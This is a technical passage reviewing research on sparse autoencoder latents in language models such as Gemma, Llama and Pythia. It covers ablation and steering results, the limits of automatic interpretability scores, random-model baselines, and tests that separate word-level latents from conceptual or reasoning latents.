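The objection is serious for the five sets of Gemma dictionaries, which account for 144 of the 208 layers. It matters little for Llama and DeepSeek, where the formula predicts almost no change. Yet the drop was significant in 59 of their 64 layers (92%), compared with 119 of 144 (83%) for Gemma. In layer 1 of Llama, removing a token-aligned latent lowered its token's logit by 1.83 on average, which divides the odds by about six. Since the latent's direction has almost no direct influence on that logit, later layers must have turned information about the current word into a prediction, perhaps because a word that has just occurred is likely to occur again soon. This is better evidence that a model uses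 these latents than any of the Gemma results.

Cho and colleagues answer the objection with different controls, chosen because their decoder directions also point towards the target token's embedding. They tested five layers of Gemma-2-2B and four of Llama-3.1-8B. In eight of the nine layers, removing token-aligned latents lowered the logit significantly more than removing these controls.

| Model | Layer | Token-aligned latents | Controls near the same embedding |
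|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1 | −0.009 | −0.003 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6 | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12 | −0.012 | +0.005 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 18 | −0.140 | +0.007 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 24 | −0.475 | −0.035 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | −1.908 | −1.318 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | −0.510 | −0.221 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | −0.974 | −0.337 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | −0.404 | −0.217 |

The controls are poorly matched, as Cho and colleagues acknowledge. They wanted controls whose cosine with the embedding was within 0.02 of the token-aligned latent's, but a typical latent had at most two such controls in Gemma and none in Llama. They used the nearest available latents instead, and the median gap in cosine was 0.18 for Gemma and 0.51 for Llama. A gap of 0.18 still seems too small to explain a fourteenfold difference at layer 24. The median change for the 315 Gemma controls that did meet the target was practically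 zero.

This reply weakens the objection for Gemma, but it would fully answer it only if the controls had been as active as the latents they replaced. The matching rule covers only the cosine, while the formula also depends on f, so removing a control that points at " snake" but barely fires at the positions in question will have almost no effect.

Liu and Deng used a control that avoids this problem. They removed latents whose promoted tokens form a coherent group, and compared each with another latent from the same layer that fired at the same position and had a matching norm. In 88% to 100% of pairs in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, removing the token-aligned latent changed the logit of its most promoted token more than removing the control did. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 across layers, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for controls. These effects are far larger than those Cho and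 colleagues found, partly because Liu and Deng tested each latent on the text where it fires most strongly. But they also chose latents for promoting certain tokens and then measured the effect on one of those tokens, so the objection fully applies to their result.

### Early and late layers

In the Gemma models, removing a latent from a late layer lowers its token's logit much more than removing one from an early layer. From the first quarter of Gemma-2-2B's layers to the last, the average drop grows 13-fold in the Gemma Scope dictionaries and 30-fold in the BatchTopK ones. In Gemma-3-1B, it grows three- to fourfold.

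Early removals instead disturb the layers that follow. To measure this, Cho and colleagues applied the logit lens at each later layer, scoring the token as if that layer were the last. They say that one layer "anchors" a later one if removals at the first significantly change the token's score at the second. Nearly every layer in the Gemma models anchors at least one later layer, and early removals cause 4 to 16 times as much total disturbance as late ones. They conclude that early latents support the computation that follows, while late latents shape the output directly.

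Both halves of this pattern have simpler explanations. An early layer has more layers after it. In a model with 26 layers, the first six have an average of 22.5 later layers, and the last six have an average of 2.5. If the total adds up the disturbance across all later layers, it would be about nine times larger for the first six layers even when every removal disturbs each later layer equally.

The effect on the output grows in later layers, as the formula for shared embeddings predicts. Activations tend to get longer from layer to layer, so latents in late layers fire more strongly, while the final division by s stays the same. Late layers also contain more latents that predict their token, and the measure suits these latents better.

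The pattern is nearly reversed in Llama, which has separate embedding and unembedding matrices. Removal does almost nothing at layer 0. The drop is largest at layer 1 (−1.83), mostly between −0.4 and −1.0 in the middle of the model, and only −0.11 at layer 30. The paper reports correlations between depth and damage only for Gemma models, so the claim that late removals do more direct damage may not hold for models without shared embeddings.

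### Recovery and the Llama Scope contrast

Recovery is the share of latents whose token keeps roughly the same rank after the removal. The study applies the logit lens to the altered activation at the same layer, ranks the vocabulary by score, and checks whether the target token's rank number is at most twice its earlier value. A token that falls from 40th to 70th counts as recovered, but one that falls from 40th to 200th does not. The threshold is somewhat looser for tokens near the top of the ranking.

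In most of the Gemma dictionaries, 62% to 71% of latents recover, compared with 96% to 98% in Llama Scope. Cho and colleagues conclude that latents in Llama Scope, unlike those in the other two families, are "locally redundant", meaning that other latents make up for a missing one. They also found less anchoring in Llama Scope, where only about a third of layers anchor a later one.

The term "recovery" is misleading. The measurement happens at the layer where the latent is removed, before any later layer runs, and the other latents' contributions don't change, so nothing can compensate for the removal. A high figure means only that the removal hardly affected the token's rank. The random controls score at least 99.96% for this reason, not because other latents make up for them.

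Shared embeddings better explain the contrast between Gemma and Llama. The logit lens scores tokens with the output matrix, while the detector chose latents that point towards a token's input embedding. In Gemma, each token's input and output vectors are the same, so removing the latent directly lowers the token's score. In Llama, they are almost at right angles, so removing the latent barely changes the score, particularly in early layers. About 60% of Llama's token-aligned latents come from its first six layers. Some of these latents may be unable to fail the test, since a token already in the lower half of the ranking can't double its rank number.

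The final output also contradicts the idea of redundancy. If other latents replaced the missing one, the output should hardly change. Llama has the highest recovery of any model in the study, but also by far the largest median drop in the logit.

Gemma-3-1B is an exception that the embeddings can't explain. It uses the same matrix for its input and output embeddings, but 90.8% of latents in its Gemma Scope dictionaries recover, compared with 68.4% in BatchTopK dictionaries for the same model. Its Gemma Scope latents also have the weakest results in the main test, so removing them may do too little to move the token's rank. The choice of dictionary also affects the result, and a model's family doesn't reliably predict it.

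### What the training method explains

The paper's abstract describes a comparison of the three families "on the same base model", but the study includes no Llama Scope dictionary for a Gemma model and no other family's dictionaries for Llama. Any difference between Llama Scope and the other families could therefore be due to the language model. The missing comparison is feasible, since Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) used BatchTopK dictionaries for the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B in *Look Before You Steer*.

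The comparisons that hold the model fixed all involve Gemma. The largest one pairs 627 latents from BatchTopK dictionaries with Gemma Scope latents for the same token in the same layer. Removing the BatchTopK latent disturbed later layers almost twice as much and pushed the token further down the final ranking, by an average of 278 places compared with 196 for the Gemma Scope latent. But recovery, the measure behind the main contrast between families, was practically the same, at 67.5% for BatchTopK and 65.6% for Gemma Scope.

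A second comparison isolates the activation function, using dictionaries of equal width for layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B. Removing a JumpReLU latent lowered its token's rank by 311 places on average, compared with 200 for a TopK latent. This reverses the first comparison, where the TopK-style dictionaries had the larger effect. Cho and colleagues infer that the activation function can't explain the differences between families, which leaves the rest of the training recipe, such as the data and the dictionary's width, as possible explanations.

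This inference depends on measuring ranks. The paper also gives logit changes for the same kinds of dictionary at several levels of sparsity, and on that measure TopK usually has the larger effect. The average change is −0.152 for TopK with 25 active latents per token and −0.039 for JumpReLU with an L0 of 26. Because the reversal depends on the choice of measure, it is weak evidence against the activation function as a cause.

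In TopK dictionaries, the average change shrinks from −0.152 to −0.036 as the number of active latents rises from 25 to 100, presumably because more latents help represent each token. JumpReLU dictionaries show no such trend with sparsity.

The clearest evidence that the training method affects how much depends on a single latent comes from two JumpReLU dictionaries for the same layer of the same model, one from Gemma Scope and one from the community set. Removing a latent typically multiplied its token's rank number by 1.4 in the Gemma Scope dictionary and by 4.2 in the community one. The activation function is the same and the widths are similar, so something else in the training must account for the difference. Cho and colleagues suggest that the cause is the length of the decoder directions, which is fixed at 1 in Gemma Scope but not in the community dictionaries. The study doesn't establish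 which part of the training is responsible, or whether training also explains the results for Llama Scope.

### Effects by type of word

Cho and colleagues also compared types of words across all six models. They counted a latent as damaging if removing it raised or lowered the logit by more than 0.1.

| Type of word | Latents | Average logit change | Damaging latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers and digits | 176 | −0.522 | 58% |
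| Function words | 1,225 | −0.220 | 38% |
| Proper nouns | 2,222 | −0.070 | 13% |
| Content nouns | 13,827 | −0.063 | 13% |
| Abbreviations | 958 | −0.033 | 9% |

A latent for "snake" would be among the content nouns, where seven out of eight removals have little effect on the measured logit. This doesn't mean that models depend on numbers more than on nouns. Gemma's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so "77" is the same token twice, and a second "7" is a plausible next token after the first. A second "snake" right after "snake" is unlikely, so its logit has little room to fall when the latent is removed. The averages also pool models whose typical effects differ a hundredfold, so a type of word that is more common among the Llama latents would look more important than it is.

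The choice of dictionary changes the effect of removing a latent most for function words. Among latents that Gemma Scope and BatchTopK share in Gemma-2-2B, removal disturbs roughly the same number of later layers with either dictionary for 93% of code and mathematics tokens, 48% of content words and 29% of function words.

### Latents that describe the input and latents that change the output

In steering, researchers add more of a latent's direction, rather than removing it as in ablation, and see what the model writes. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, used steering to separate latents that describe the input from latents that change the output. They gave each latent two scores, both based on the 20 tokens its decoder direction promotes most under the logit lens.

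The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are among those 20. For the output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and set the latent to ten times the strongest activation present. They then measured how much more likely the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens became as the next word, adjusting slightly for its rank.

Among 100 random latents from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, few had both a high input score and a high output score. Latents in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Those in the last third tended to have high output scores and input scores near zero, and those in the layers between had low scores on both. A latent at layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B that fires on "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. A latent at layer 22 that promotes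 "hair" has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Judged only by the tokens it promotes, each would look like a latent for one word.

When Arad and colleagues turned up the "hair" latent, the model wrote about a girl in a crowd with messy hair. Moderate steering with the "primary" latent had no clear effect, but at high strength the model wrote "school" over and over. The five tokens this latent promotes most are all spellings of "primary", so "school" most likely came from later layers processing the added direction as if the word "primary" were already in the text. Latents with high scores on both measures often behave similarly. One for "contact" made the model write "lenses", and one for "long" made it write "term".

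These examples show that a model can use the direction of a latent that only detects a word, but that the effect appears in the words that follow. The ablation study measured the logit of "primary" and not of "school", so this effect would not have shown up in its results. Steering at such strengths also pushes activations well outside their normal range, so it can't show how much the model relies on the latent in ordinary text.

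The distinction helps in choosing latents for steering. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average score at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B from 0.293 to 0.546, and at layer 31 from 0.387 to 0.470. The two- to threefold improvement in the paper's abstract comes from comparing the filtered results with lower scores published by the benchmark's creators. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found gains of 70% to 80% from the same filter in three models. Token-level latents still give only crude control over the output. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that strong steering with standard SAEs often makes a model repeat particular tokens, whereas latents for broader meanings change what the text is about.

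Some latents that change the output are tied to the first letter of the next token rather than to a whole word. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* identifies 114 of them in the last layer of Gemma-2-2B, counting a latent if at least 90 of the 100 tokens it promotes most, or of the 100 it suppresses most, begin with the same character. One for R is active on 16% of all tokens, while a narrower one for words that begin with "sl" is active on 0.6%. When a model is about to write "snake", a latent for S could contribute part of the word's score, and that part would remain if the latent for "snake" were removed.

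## What automatic interpretability scores reward

A large dictionary has too many latents for people to label by hand, so researchers use language models to describe the latents and check the descriptions. The checks produce an automatic interpretability score, which many papers treat as a measure of SAE quality. Latents for a single word tend to score well. But latents from language models with random weights also score well, and most of those latents respond to single tokens too.

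### How a latent gets its score

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) set out a procedure that much later work follows. They run text through the model and its SAE and record where each latent fires. For each latent, they show a language model 40 passages of 32 tokens in which the latent fired, with the active tokens highlighted, and the model writes a short description. A second language model, the scorer, receives this description and other passages and has to work out where the latent fires.

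The scorer's task varies by method. In simulation, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023 for single neurons, the scorer predicts how strongly the latent fires at every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real values. In detection, it predicts whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, it receives passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether the latent fired on the marked tokens. Researchers usually report detection and fuzzing as an AUROC, the probability that the scorer rates a random correct example above a random incorrect one. The AUROC is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0.5 for random guessing.

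### A word and an idea in the same test

A hypothetical latent that fires on every spelling of "snake" is easy to describe as "the word 'snake'", because the describing model is given 40 passages with that word highlighted. A second hypothetical latent, which fires where someone changes a plan, is harder to describe. The highlighted words might be "instead" in "we had booked the ferry but drove instead", "scrapped" in "the council scrapped the bridge" and "actually" in "actually, let's meet at noon". The model has to identify what these have in common, and could easily produce a description like "adverbs and verbs in everyday writing".

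The second latent is also harder to score, even with a good description. For the snake latent, the scorer can accept a passage with "snake" marked and reject one with "porch" marked just by comparing spellings. For the second latent, it may have to decide whether "instead" in "she ordered soup instead of salad" signals a change of plan or only a choice. A one-line description is unlikely to convey where the latent's boundary between the two lies.

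If the scorer answers only yes or no, the AUROC is the average of the share of correct marks it accepts and the share of incorrect marks it rejects. Suppose it makes no mistakes on the snake latent, but for the change-of-plan latent it accepts 7 of 10 correct marks and rejects 9 of 10 incorrect ones. The scores are then 1.0 and (0.7 + 0.9)/2 = 0.8. The gap comes from how hard each pattern is to put into words and doesn't depend on how much the model uses either latent.

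Other parts of the procedure also favour latents with a simple trigger. Paulo and colleagues expect 32-token passages to be too short to reveal patterns that extend over longer text. They also found a latent in Gemma-2-9B that makes the model write words about reputation. Its effect is easy to describe, but the text that activates it has no simple pattern, and its detection score is only 0.6.

Paulo and colleagues note that a description that gives the right word but misses the context can score high on fuzzing and lower on detection, especially for common tokens. Suppose a latent fires on "the" only in mathematical text, and its description is just "the word 'the'". In fuzzing, a scorer using this description correctly favours marks on "the" over marks on other words. In detection, the scorer can't tell which passages activate the latent, because nearly every passage contains "the". Detection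 is much worse at catching such descriptions for rarer words. Randomly chosen passages almost never contain "snake", so the description "the word 'snake'" would still pass for a latent that fires on the word only in texts about animals.

### Trained and random language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested whether high scores require a language model that has learned anything. They used five models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open research models, and compared five versions of each.

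The first was the trained model, and the second was the same model at step 0, before any training. The third had all its weights replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained weight matrices. The fourth was like the third but kept the trained embedding and unembedding matrices. The last, a noise control, kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred.

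Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on these models, with 32 active latents per token and 64 times as many latents as the activation vector has dimensions. They picked 100 random latents from each SAE, and Llama 3.1 70B described them and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random models overlapped across the layers, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. Detection scoring gave similar results, as did training the SAEs on ten times as much text, which the researchers tried on two of the models.

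The gap was wider in small models, where latents from random versions scored relatively low. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose automatic scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. It is still unclear why the gap narrows in larger models. Dictionary width could be a factor, since the SAEs for Pythia-70M have fewer latents than there are tokens in the vocabulary, while those for Pythia-6.9B have about five latents per token. In a random model, tokens that had to share a latent would have nothing in common, so the latent would be hard to describe. However, scores remained stable when Heap and colleagues varied the width for Pythia-160M from about 12,000 to 98,000 latents.

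Fuzzing is a doubtful basis for judging any single latent. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored about 250 latents in each of two models, changing one part of the procedure at a time. When they reworded only the descriptions, stable differences between latents accounted for about 25% of the variation in fuzzing scores, compared with 82% and 93% for detection. But when they drew new example passages at random, the ten latents with the best detection scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as chance would predict.

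Average scores are much steadier than individual scores. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one Gemma Scope dictionary five times with different random seeds and got an average of 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. Heap and colleagues base their main result on averages, so the unreliability of individual scores does not undermine it.

### How activation spreads over tokens

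Heap and colleagues expected latents from trained and random models to differ in kind, even with similar scores. To measure this, they took the passages in which a latent fired most strongly, added up its activation on each token, and calculated the entropy of the result. If pᵢ is the share of the total that falls on token i, the standard formula is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

A latent that fires only on " snake" has an entropy of 0. If 80% of its activation falls on " snake", 10% on " Snake" and 10% on " snakes", the entropy is 0.64. A change-of-plan latent that fires equally on ten different words has an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30.

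The published values are all below 1, so they must use a different scale from the formula above. Under that formula, two equally active tokens would already give 0.69, but latents from the noise control, which fire on a wide mix of words, have published values around 0.55. The published values are therefore meaningful only in comparison with each other.

Entropy rises from layer to layer in trained models but stays low at every depth in random ones. The paper's appendix contains dashboards for 16 latents from each version of Pythia-6.9B, two from every fourth layer. The table averages their values for the earlier and later layers.

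| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 | Fuzzing score, layers 0–12 | Fuzzing score, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Step 0 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Random, including embeddings | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Random, trained embeddings kept | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Noise control | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

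In the later layers, latents from the random models have less than a fifth of the entropy of those from the trained model, and higher fuzzing scores. Each figure covers only eight latents, so the difference in scores could be due to chance, but it would also be expected if the score favours simple triggers. In their larger sample, Heap and colleagues found that latents in random models scored lower the more their activation was spread out.

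The relationship was weaker in the trained model because some of its latents had both high entropy and high scores. One latent at layer 20 fires on pieces of surnames such as "Dunham" and "Jolie", with an entropy of 0.64 and a score of 0.90. Among the 48 dashboards for random models, the latent with the highest entropy has an entropy of 0.37 and a score of only 0.66. The average interpretability score does not show this difference, which may be the best sign in the data that the trained model has learned something.

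Entropy is an imperfect measure of abstraction because it treats every spelling as a separate token. A latent that fires equally on six spellings of "snake" gets the same value as one that does so on six unrelated words. But this is unlikely to explain the rise in entropy in trained models. Trained embeddings already make spelling variants similar at layer 0, where the two sampled latents have the lowest entropies of any sampled from the trained model.

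Some descriptions in the appendix score highly but look wrong. In the fully randomised model, one latent's excerpts all contain "cou", as in "couple" and the French "Découvrir". Its description is "Polite expressions of gratitude", yet it scores 0.95. Another fires on the end of "undaunted", "vaunted" and "haunted" and scores 0.93 with a description about the token "ol". The excerpts may show only part of what these latents fire on. The scorer may also sometimes succeed without using the description. If it judges several passages together, as in Paulo and colleagues' illustration of the method, and the same odd fragment is marked in many of them, it could label those marks correct based on the repetition alone. This would give latents for one token a further advantage.

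### What has to be learned

An SAE trained on a random model can learn latents for single tokens because each token still has a fixed embedding. The embedding for " snake" is random, but it is the same every time the token occurs. Although the random layers add to this vector, the result still depends heavily on the token.

The noise control supports this explanation. It keeps all the trained weights and lacks only the fixed link between a token and its vector, but its latents score no better than guessing. The comparison isn't perfect, since a trained model that receives noise is far outside its normal conditions. Heap and colleagues also consider whether random networks make their inputs sparser. In small experiments, passing data through a random two-layer network made it easier to encode sparsely, even when the data was Gaussian noise. But sparsity alone can't explain the scores, because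 the noise control should then have scored better.

A high score for a latent that fires on one token is not evidence that the model has learned anything, though a trained model may still use the latent's direction.

Random embeddings, however, make "Snake" and " snakes" no more alike than any other two tokens. Random attention layers might make them slightly similar by mixing in nearby words, since variants occur in similar contexts, but this effect is probably too weak to matter. If so, grouping the variants requires learned embeddings.

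The sampled latents are consistent with this inference but don't prove it. In the models with random embeddings, a typical latent seems to fire on a single token, which may occur inside several words. For instance, one latent fires on "Cand" in "Candle", "Candice" and "Candyland". These words share only that fragment, though they can look like a related family. When a description names several tokens, they tend to be unrelated, such as "audio" and "laid", or "core", "literature", "meals" and "fog".

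A layer 28 latent in the model that kept its trained embeddings gives the clearest contrast. Its excerpts include "the Queen Mother", "Mothers' Day" and "mother's Day", so it probably fires on both capitalised and lower-case forms of "mother". All the layers between the embeddings and this latent are random, so the grouping must come from the embeddings. But other latents in the same model combine unrelated words, such as "looks" and "trail", and a few examples can't show how common either pattern is. Researchers could measure this by counting how often the tokens that share a latent are variants of one word, in models with and without trained embeddings.

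Even if the inference is right, a latent that covers every spelling of "snake" would be evidence of learning in the embedding matrix, but not of learning in any later layer.

### Consistency and complexity

An interpretability score measures only how well a description works, so it can't separate the snake latent from the change-of-plan latent by the kind of pattern each follows. In June 2024, Anthropic researchers used a rubric that assesses the kind of pattern separately. Raters gave each latent one score for consistency and another for complexity, both from 1 to 5. The rubric was part of a blind comparison of two types of SAE, published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series on interpretability.

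On the consistency scale, a 5 means a clear pattern with no exceptions, a 4 allows one or two exceptions, and a 3 allows quite a few. A 2 means a broad theme without much structure, and a 1 means no visible pattern. The complexity scale runs from latents for a single word or token at the bottom to rich latents that fire in diverse contexts at the top. The snake latent would get a 5 for consistency and a very low score for complexity. The change-of-plan latent might get a 3 or 4 for consistency but would rank near the top for complexity. If researchers averaged only the consistency scores, an SAE full of word detectors could score higher than one with more interesting latents.

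The raters saw the strongest examples and several lower ranges of activation, but not the weakest, because weak activations look recognisably different in the two types of SAE and would have revealed which type a latent came from. Omitting them was sensible for a blind test, but it means that a latent could get a 5 for consistency while firing weakly on unrelated words.

In an automatic test from August 2024, also in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a language model is given examples of when a latent fires and must choose which of two new prompts activates it. According to the instructions, the surrounding context may matter as much as the token. But if the latent fires on a rare word such as "snake", the model can usually choose correctly without considering context, because only one of the prompts contains the word. Context would matter more if both did.

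SAEBench, the set of tests that Karvonen and colleagues assembled, covers reconstruction, sparsity, automatic interpretability and the absorption rate. In its sparse probing test, a simple classifier uses a few latents to recognise properties such as the language or topic of a text. The remaining tests change or remove latents to see whether this erases a bias, removes knowledge or alters one fact without affecting others. None of the tests measures complexity or how far a latent depends on one token.

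A dictionary with many token-aligned latents could do well on several of these tests. It might do well even on sparse probing, which seems to require broader latents, because a latent for the keyword "def" might be enough to recognise much Python code. The interpretability score is also hard to validate. Chanin checked other SAEBench tests on artificial activations with known features, but could not check the interpretability score this way because those features have no meaning that a language model could describe.

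### Random SAEs on a trained model

Heap and colleagues randomized the language model and trained the SAE normally. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead used trained language models, mainly Gemma-2-2B, and prevented parts of the SAE from learning.

In one version, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values while the encoder learned. In the "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could change but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value. In the last, the encoder directions stayed random, so training could adjust only the firing thresholds and the decoder. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 with an L0 of 160. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, while leaving other facts intact.

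| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues scored 200 random latents from each SAE. GPT-4o-mini described each latent from up to 15 passages, then tried to pick out the half of 100 new passages that activated it. The fully trained SAE averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. The frozen SAEs also had latents with abstract descriptions, such as words for kindness and other positive traits. Heap and colleagues found mostly single-token latents in random models, so the more abstract latents probably depend more on training the language model than on letting the SAE learn its directions freely.

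The claim in the paper's abstract that the random baselines match trained SAEs is too strong, because no single baseline matches them on every measure. The abstract's probing figure comes from the frozen decoder, and its editing figure comes from the soft-frozen one. Across several layers, models and SAE types, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 reconstruction comparisons, 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

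The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than it sounds. A direction equal to 0.8 times its starting value plus 0.6 times a useful direction at right angles to it meets the constraint, and has a cosine of 0.6 with the useful direction. In an ordinary dictionary for an earlier layer of the same model, the main latent for words that start with S has about the same cosine with its probe. So a soft-frozen latent could learn to represent a word or a first letter about as closely as that latent does. With a stricter limit of 0.95, the scores fell only slightly, to 0.64 for probing and 0.68 for editing, but the researchers did not report interpretability for that version.

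Their experiment on artificial data is stronger evidence that an SAE can score well while recovering few features. They generated activations from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others, and trained four types of SAE. All four explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43%. The result also supports the frequency account of token-aligned latents.

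Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. The frozen encoder is the most demanding baseline for interpretability, because the encoder determines when a latent fires and the score depends on that. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE's latents averaged 0.90. The score can therefore distinguish learned firing patterns from random ones, but it can't show whether a learned pattern tracks a word or an idea.

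## Tests that separate a word from its meaning

In ordinary text, the word "snake" and references to the animal usually appear together, so a latent for either one fires on much the same passages. Two tests can separate them, one using text that refers to the animal without the word "snake" and the other using text where the word means something else.

| Invented sentence | Latent for the word "snake" | Latent for the animal |
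|---|---|---|
| The snake swallowed the rat. | fires | fires |
| The python coiled around the rat. | silent | fires |
| The road snakes up to the monastery. | fires | silent |
| The train was late again. | silent | silent |

Neither test is perfect. A latent could fire on "Python" just because it responds to a list of reptile names. A stricter test would use a sentence without such names, such as "It had no legs, and it swallowed the rat head first." The verb "snakes" alludes to the animal's shape, so a conceptual latent might reasonably fire on it weakly. Word order also matters because these models process text from left to right. In "A snake of cars stretched to the border", the model processes " snake" before any later word shows that there is no animal.

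### Injecting tokens into ordinary text

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues applied both tests to latents that seem to represent reasoning. Models that work through a problem step by step often write words like "wait", "first" and "therefore", so a latent that appears to track reasoning may track only these words.

To find candidates, they compared 1,000 passages of written-out reasoning with 1,000 passages from the Pile, a large collection of general text. The reasoning came from either s1K, which contains difficult mathematics problems, or General Inquiry, which covers many subjects. For each latent, they recorded the highest activation in each 64-token passage and calculated Cohen's d, the difference between the reasoning and Pile averages divided by their pooled standard deviation. They chose the 100 latents with the highest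 d as candidates.

The percentages below therefore apply to latents that a common search method would select as candidate reasoning latents, not to whole dictionaries. The method selects for any difference between the two collections, including subject and style. Because it uses the highest activation in each passage, it also favours latents that fire strongly on a single word.

For each candidate latent, Ma and colleagues found the tokens that activated it most in the reasoning text. They then inserted three of these tokens into passages from the Pile, at the start, spread through the text, or in place of random words. In other versions, they inserted pairs or triples of neighbouring tokens, or tokens along with the words that usually precede them. A latent that tracks reasoning should hardly activate when "wait", "first" and "therefore" appear at the start of a football report.

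They again used Cohen's d to measure the change in activation, and classified each latent by its largest effect across eight ways of inserting tokens. The table gives the results for the 14 main configurations, each a combination of a model, a layer and a reasoning collection.

| Class | Cohen's d after injection | Range across configurations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 23–66% | 44% |
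| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 6–16% | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 14–25% | 18% |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2 | 10–55% | 26% |

Across the 14 main configurations, 45% to 90% of candidates activate after injection, counting the first three classes together. Including the other eight configurations, which use additional models or different ways of ranking the candidates, widens the range to between 43% and 96%. The paper's abstract gives the narrower range for all 22.

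Counting weak effects overstates the result. If activations followed a bell curve, a d of 0.2 would mean that a random passage with injected tokens activates the latent more than a random untouched one 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. At a d of 0.8, the figure is 71%. In Gemma-2-2B, 43% to 56% of candidates fell into one of the three token-driven classes, but only 1% or 2% showed a large effect. The 44% average for large effects in the main configurations is a better summary.

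Ma and colleagues also compared activations directly for layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct. Injection raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 they measured on real reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for reasoning text, so a few very strong responses must account for much of the match.

None of the eight ways of inserting tokens uses randomly chosen words as a control, so a latent that reacts to any sudden break in the text would count as token-driven. A token-driven latent also isn't necessarily token-aligned, since its three tokens may be different words, such as "first", "next" and "then". The test works only if the inserted words don't themselves introduce the concept being tested. Adding "fangs" and "venom" to a football report introduces the concept of snakes, so a latent that represents that concept should respond. Adding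 "wait" and "therefore" doesn't turn a football report into reasoning, so the test is fairer for the latents in this study.

### Paraphrases and counterexamples

Candidates that didn't respond to injection might still respond to meaning. To test up to 20 of them in each configuration, Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro guess what each latent detects. In each round, Gemini wrote five texts that fit its guess but contained no reasoning, and five paraphrases of reasoning passages that had strongly activated the latent. A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if it activated the latent at more than half of its maximum on reasoning text. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search ended once Gemini had found three false positives and three false negatives, or after ten rounds, and Gemini then gave its verdict.

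None of the 248 latents tested in the main configurations qualified as a reasoning latent, and 236 of these verdicts from Gemini were high-confidence. Another 126 latents in the remaining configurations failed.

Some of the failures clearly involve wording. One latent in Gemma-3-4B-Instruct fired on passages that break a calculation into parts. It also fired strongly on instructions to pack china by wrapping the plates "separately" and cushioning the cups "individually", but not on a paraphrase that explained shortcuts for multiplying large numbers. According to Gemini, the latent responds to vocabulary for handling things one at a time.

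Other failures are less convincing because the paraphrases seem to remove the reasoning along with the wording. The reasoning passages in this configuration are mostly first-person plans for answering a question. One paraphrase only states that healthcare benefits from machine learning and lists some applications, so a latent for planning an answer should not activate on it. The false positives, such as instructions for packing china, can also contain a plan. A latent for step-by-step procedure would therefore fail this test even though it is conceptual. The results count against the label "reasoning", but they don't show that all 248 latents respond to particular words.

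The search could also try up to 50 times to find each kind of counterexample, which is a demanding standard. No latent passed, so it is unclear whether even a good conceptual latent could.

A simpler comparison in the paper's appendix may be more informative. For the same layer of the same Gemma-3 model, the 100 candidates chosen using s1K and the 100 chosen using General Inquiry shared only 11 to 32 latents. If the method were finding latents for reasoning in general, the two lists should overlap much more.

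Amplifying the top three candidates in Gemma-3-12B-Instruct didn't help the model reason either. Accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, stayed the same or fell. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. The abstract calls these changes minimal, which is hard to reconcile with the GPQA scores.

### Token concentration

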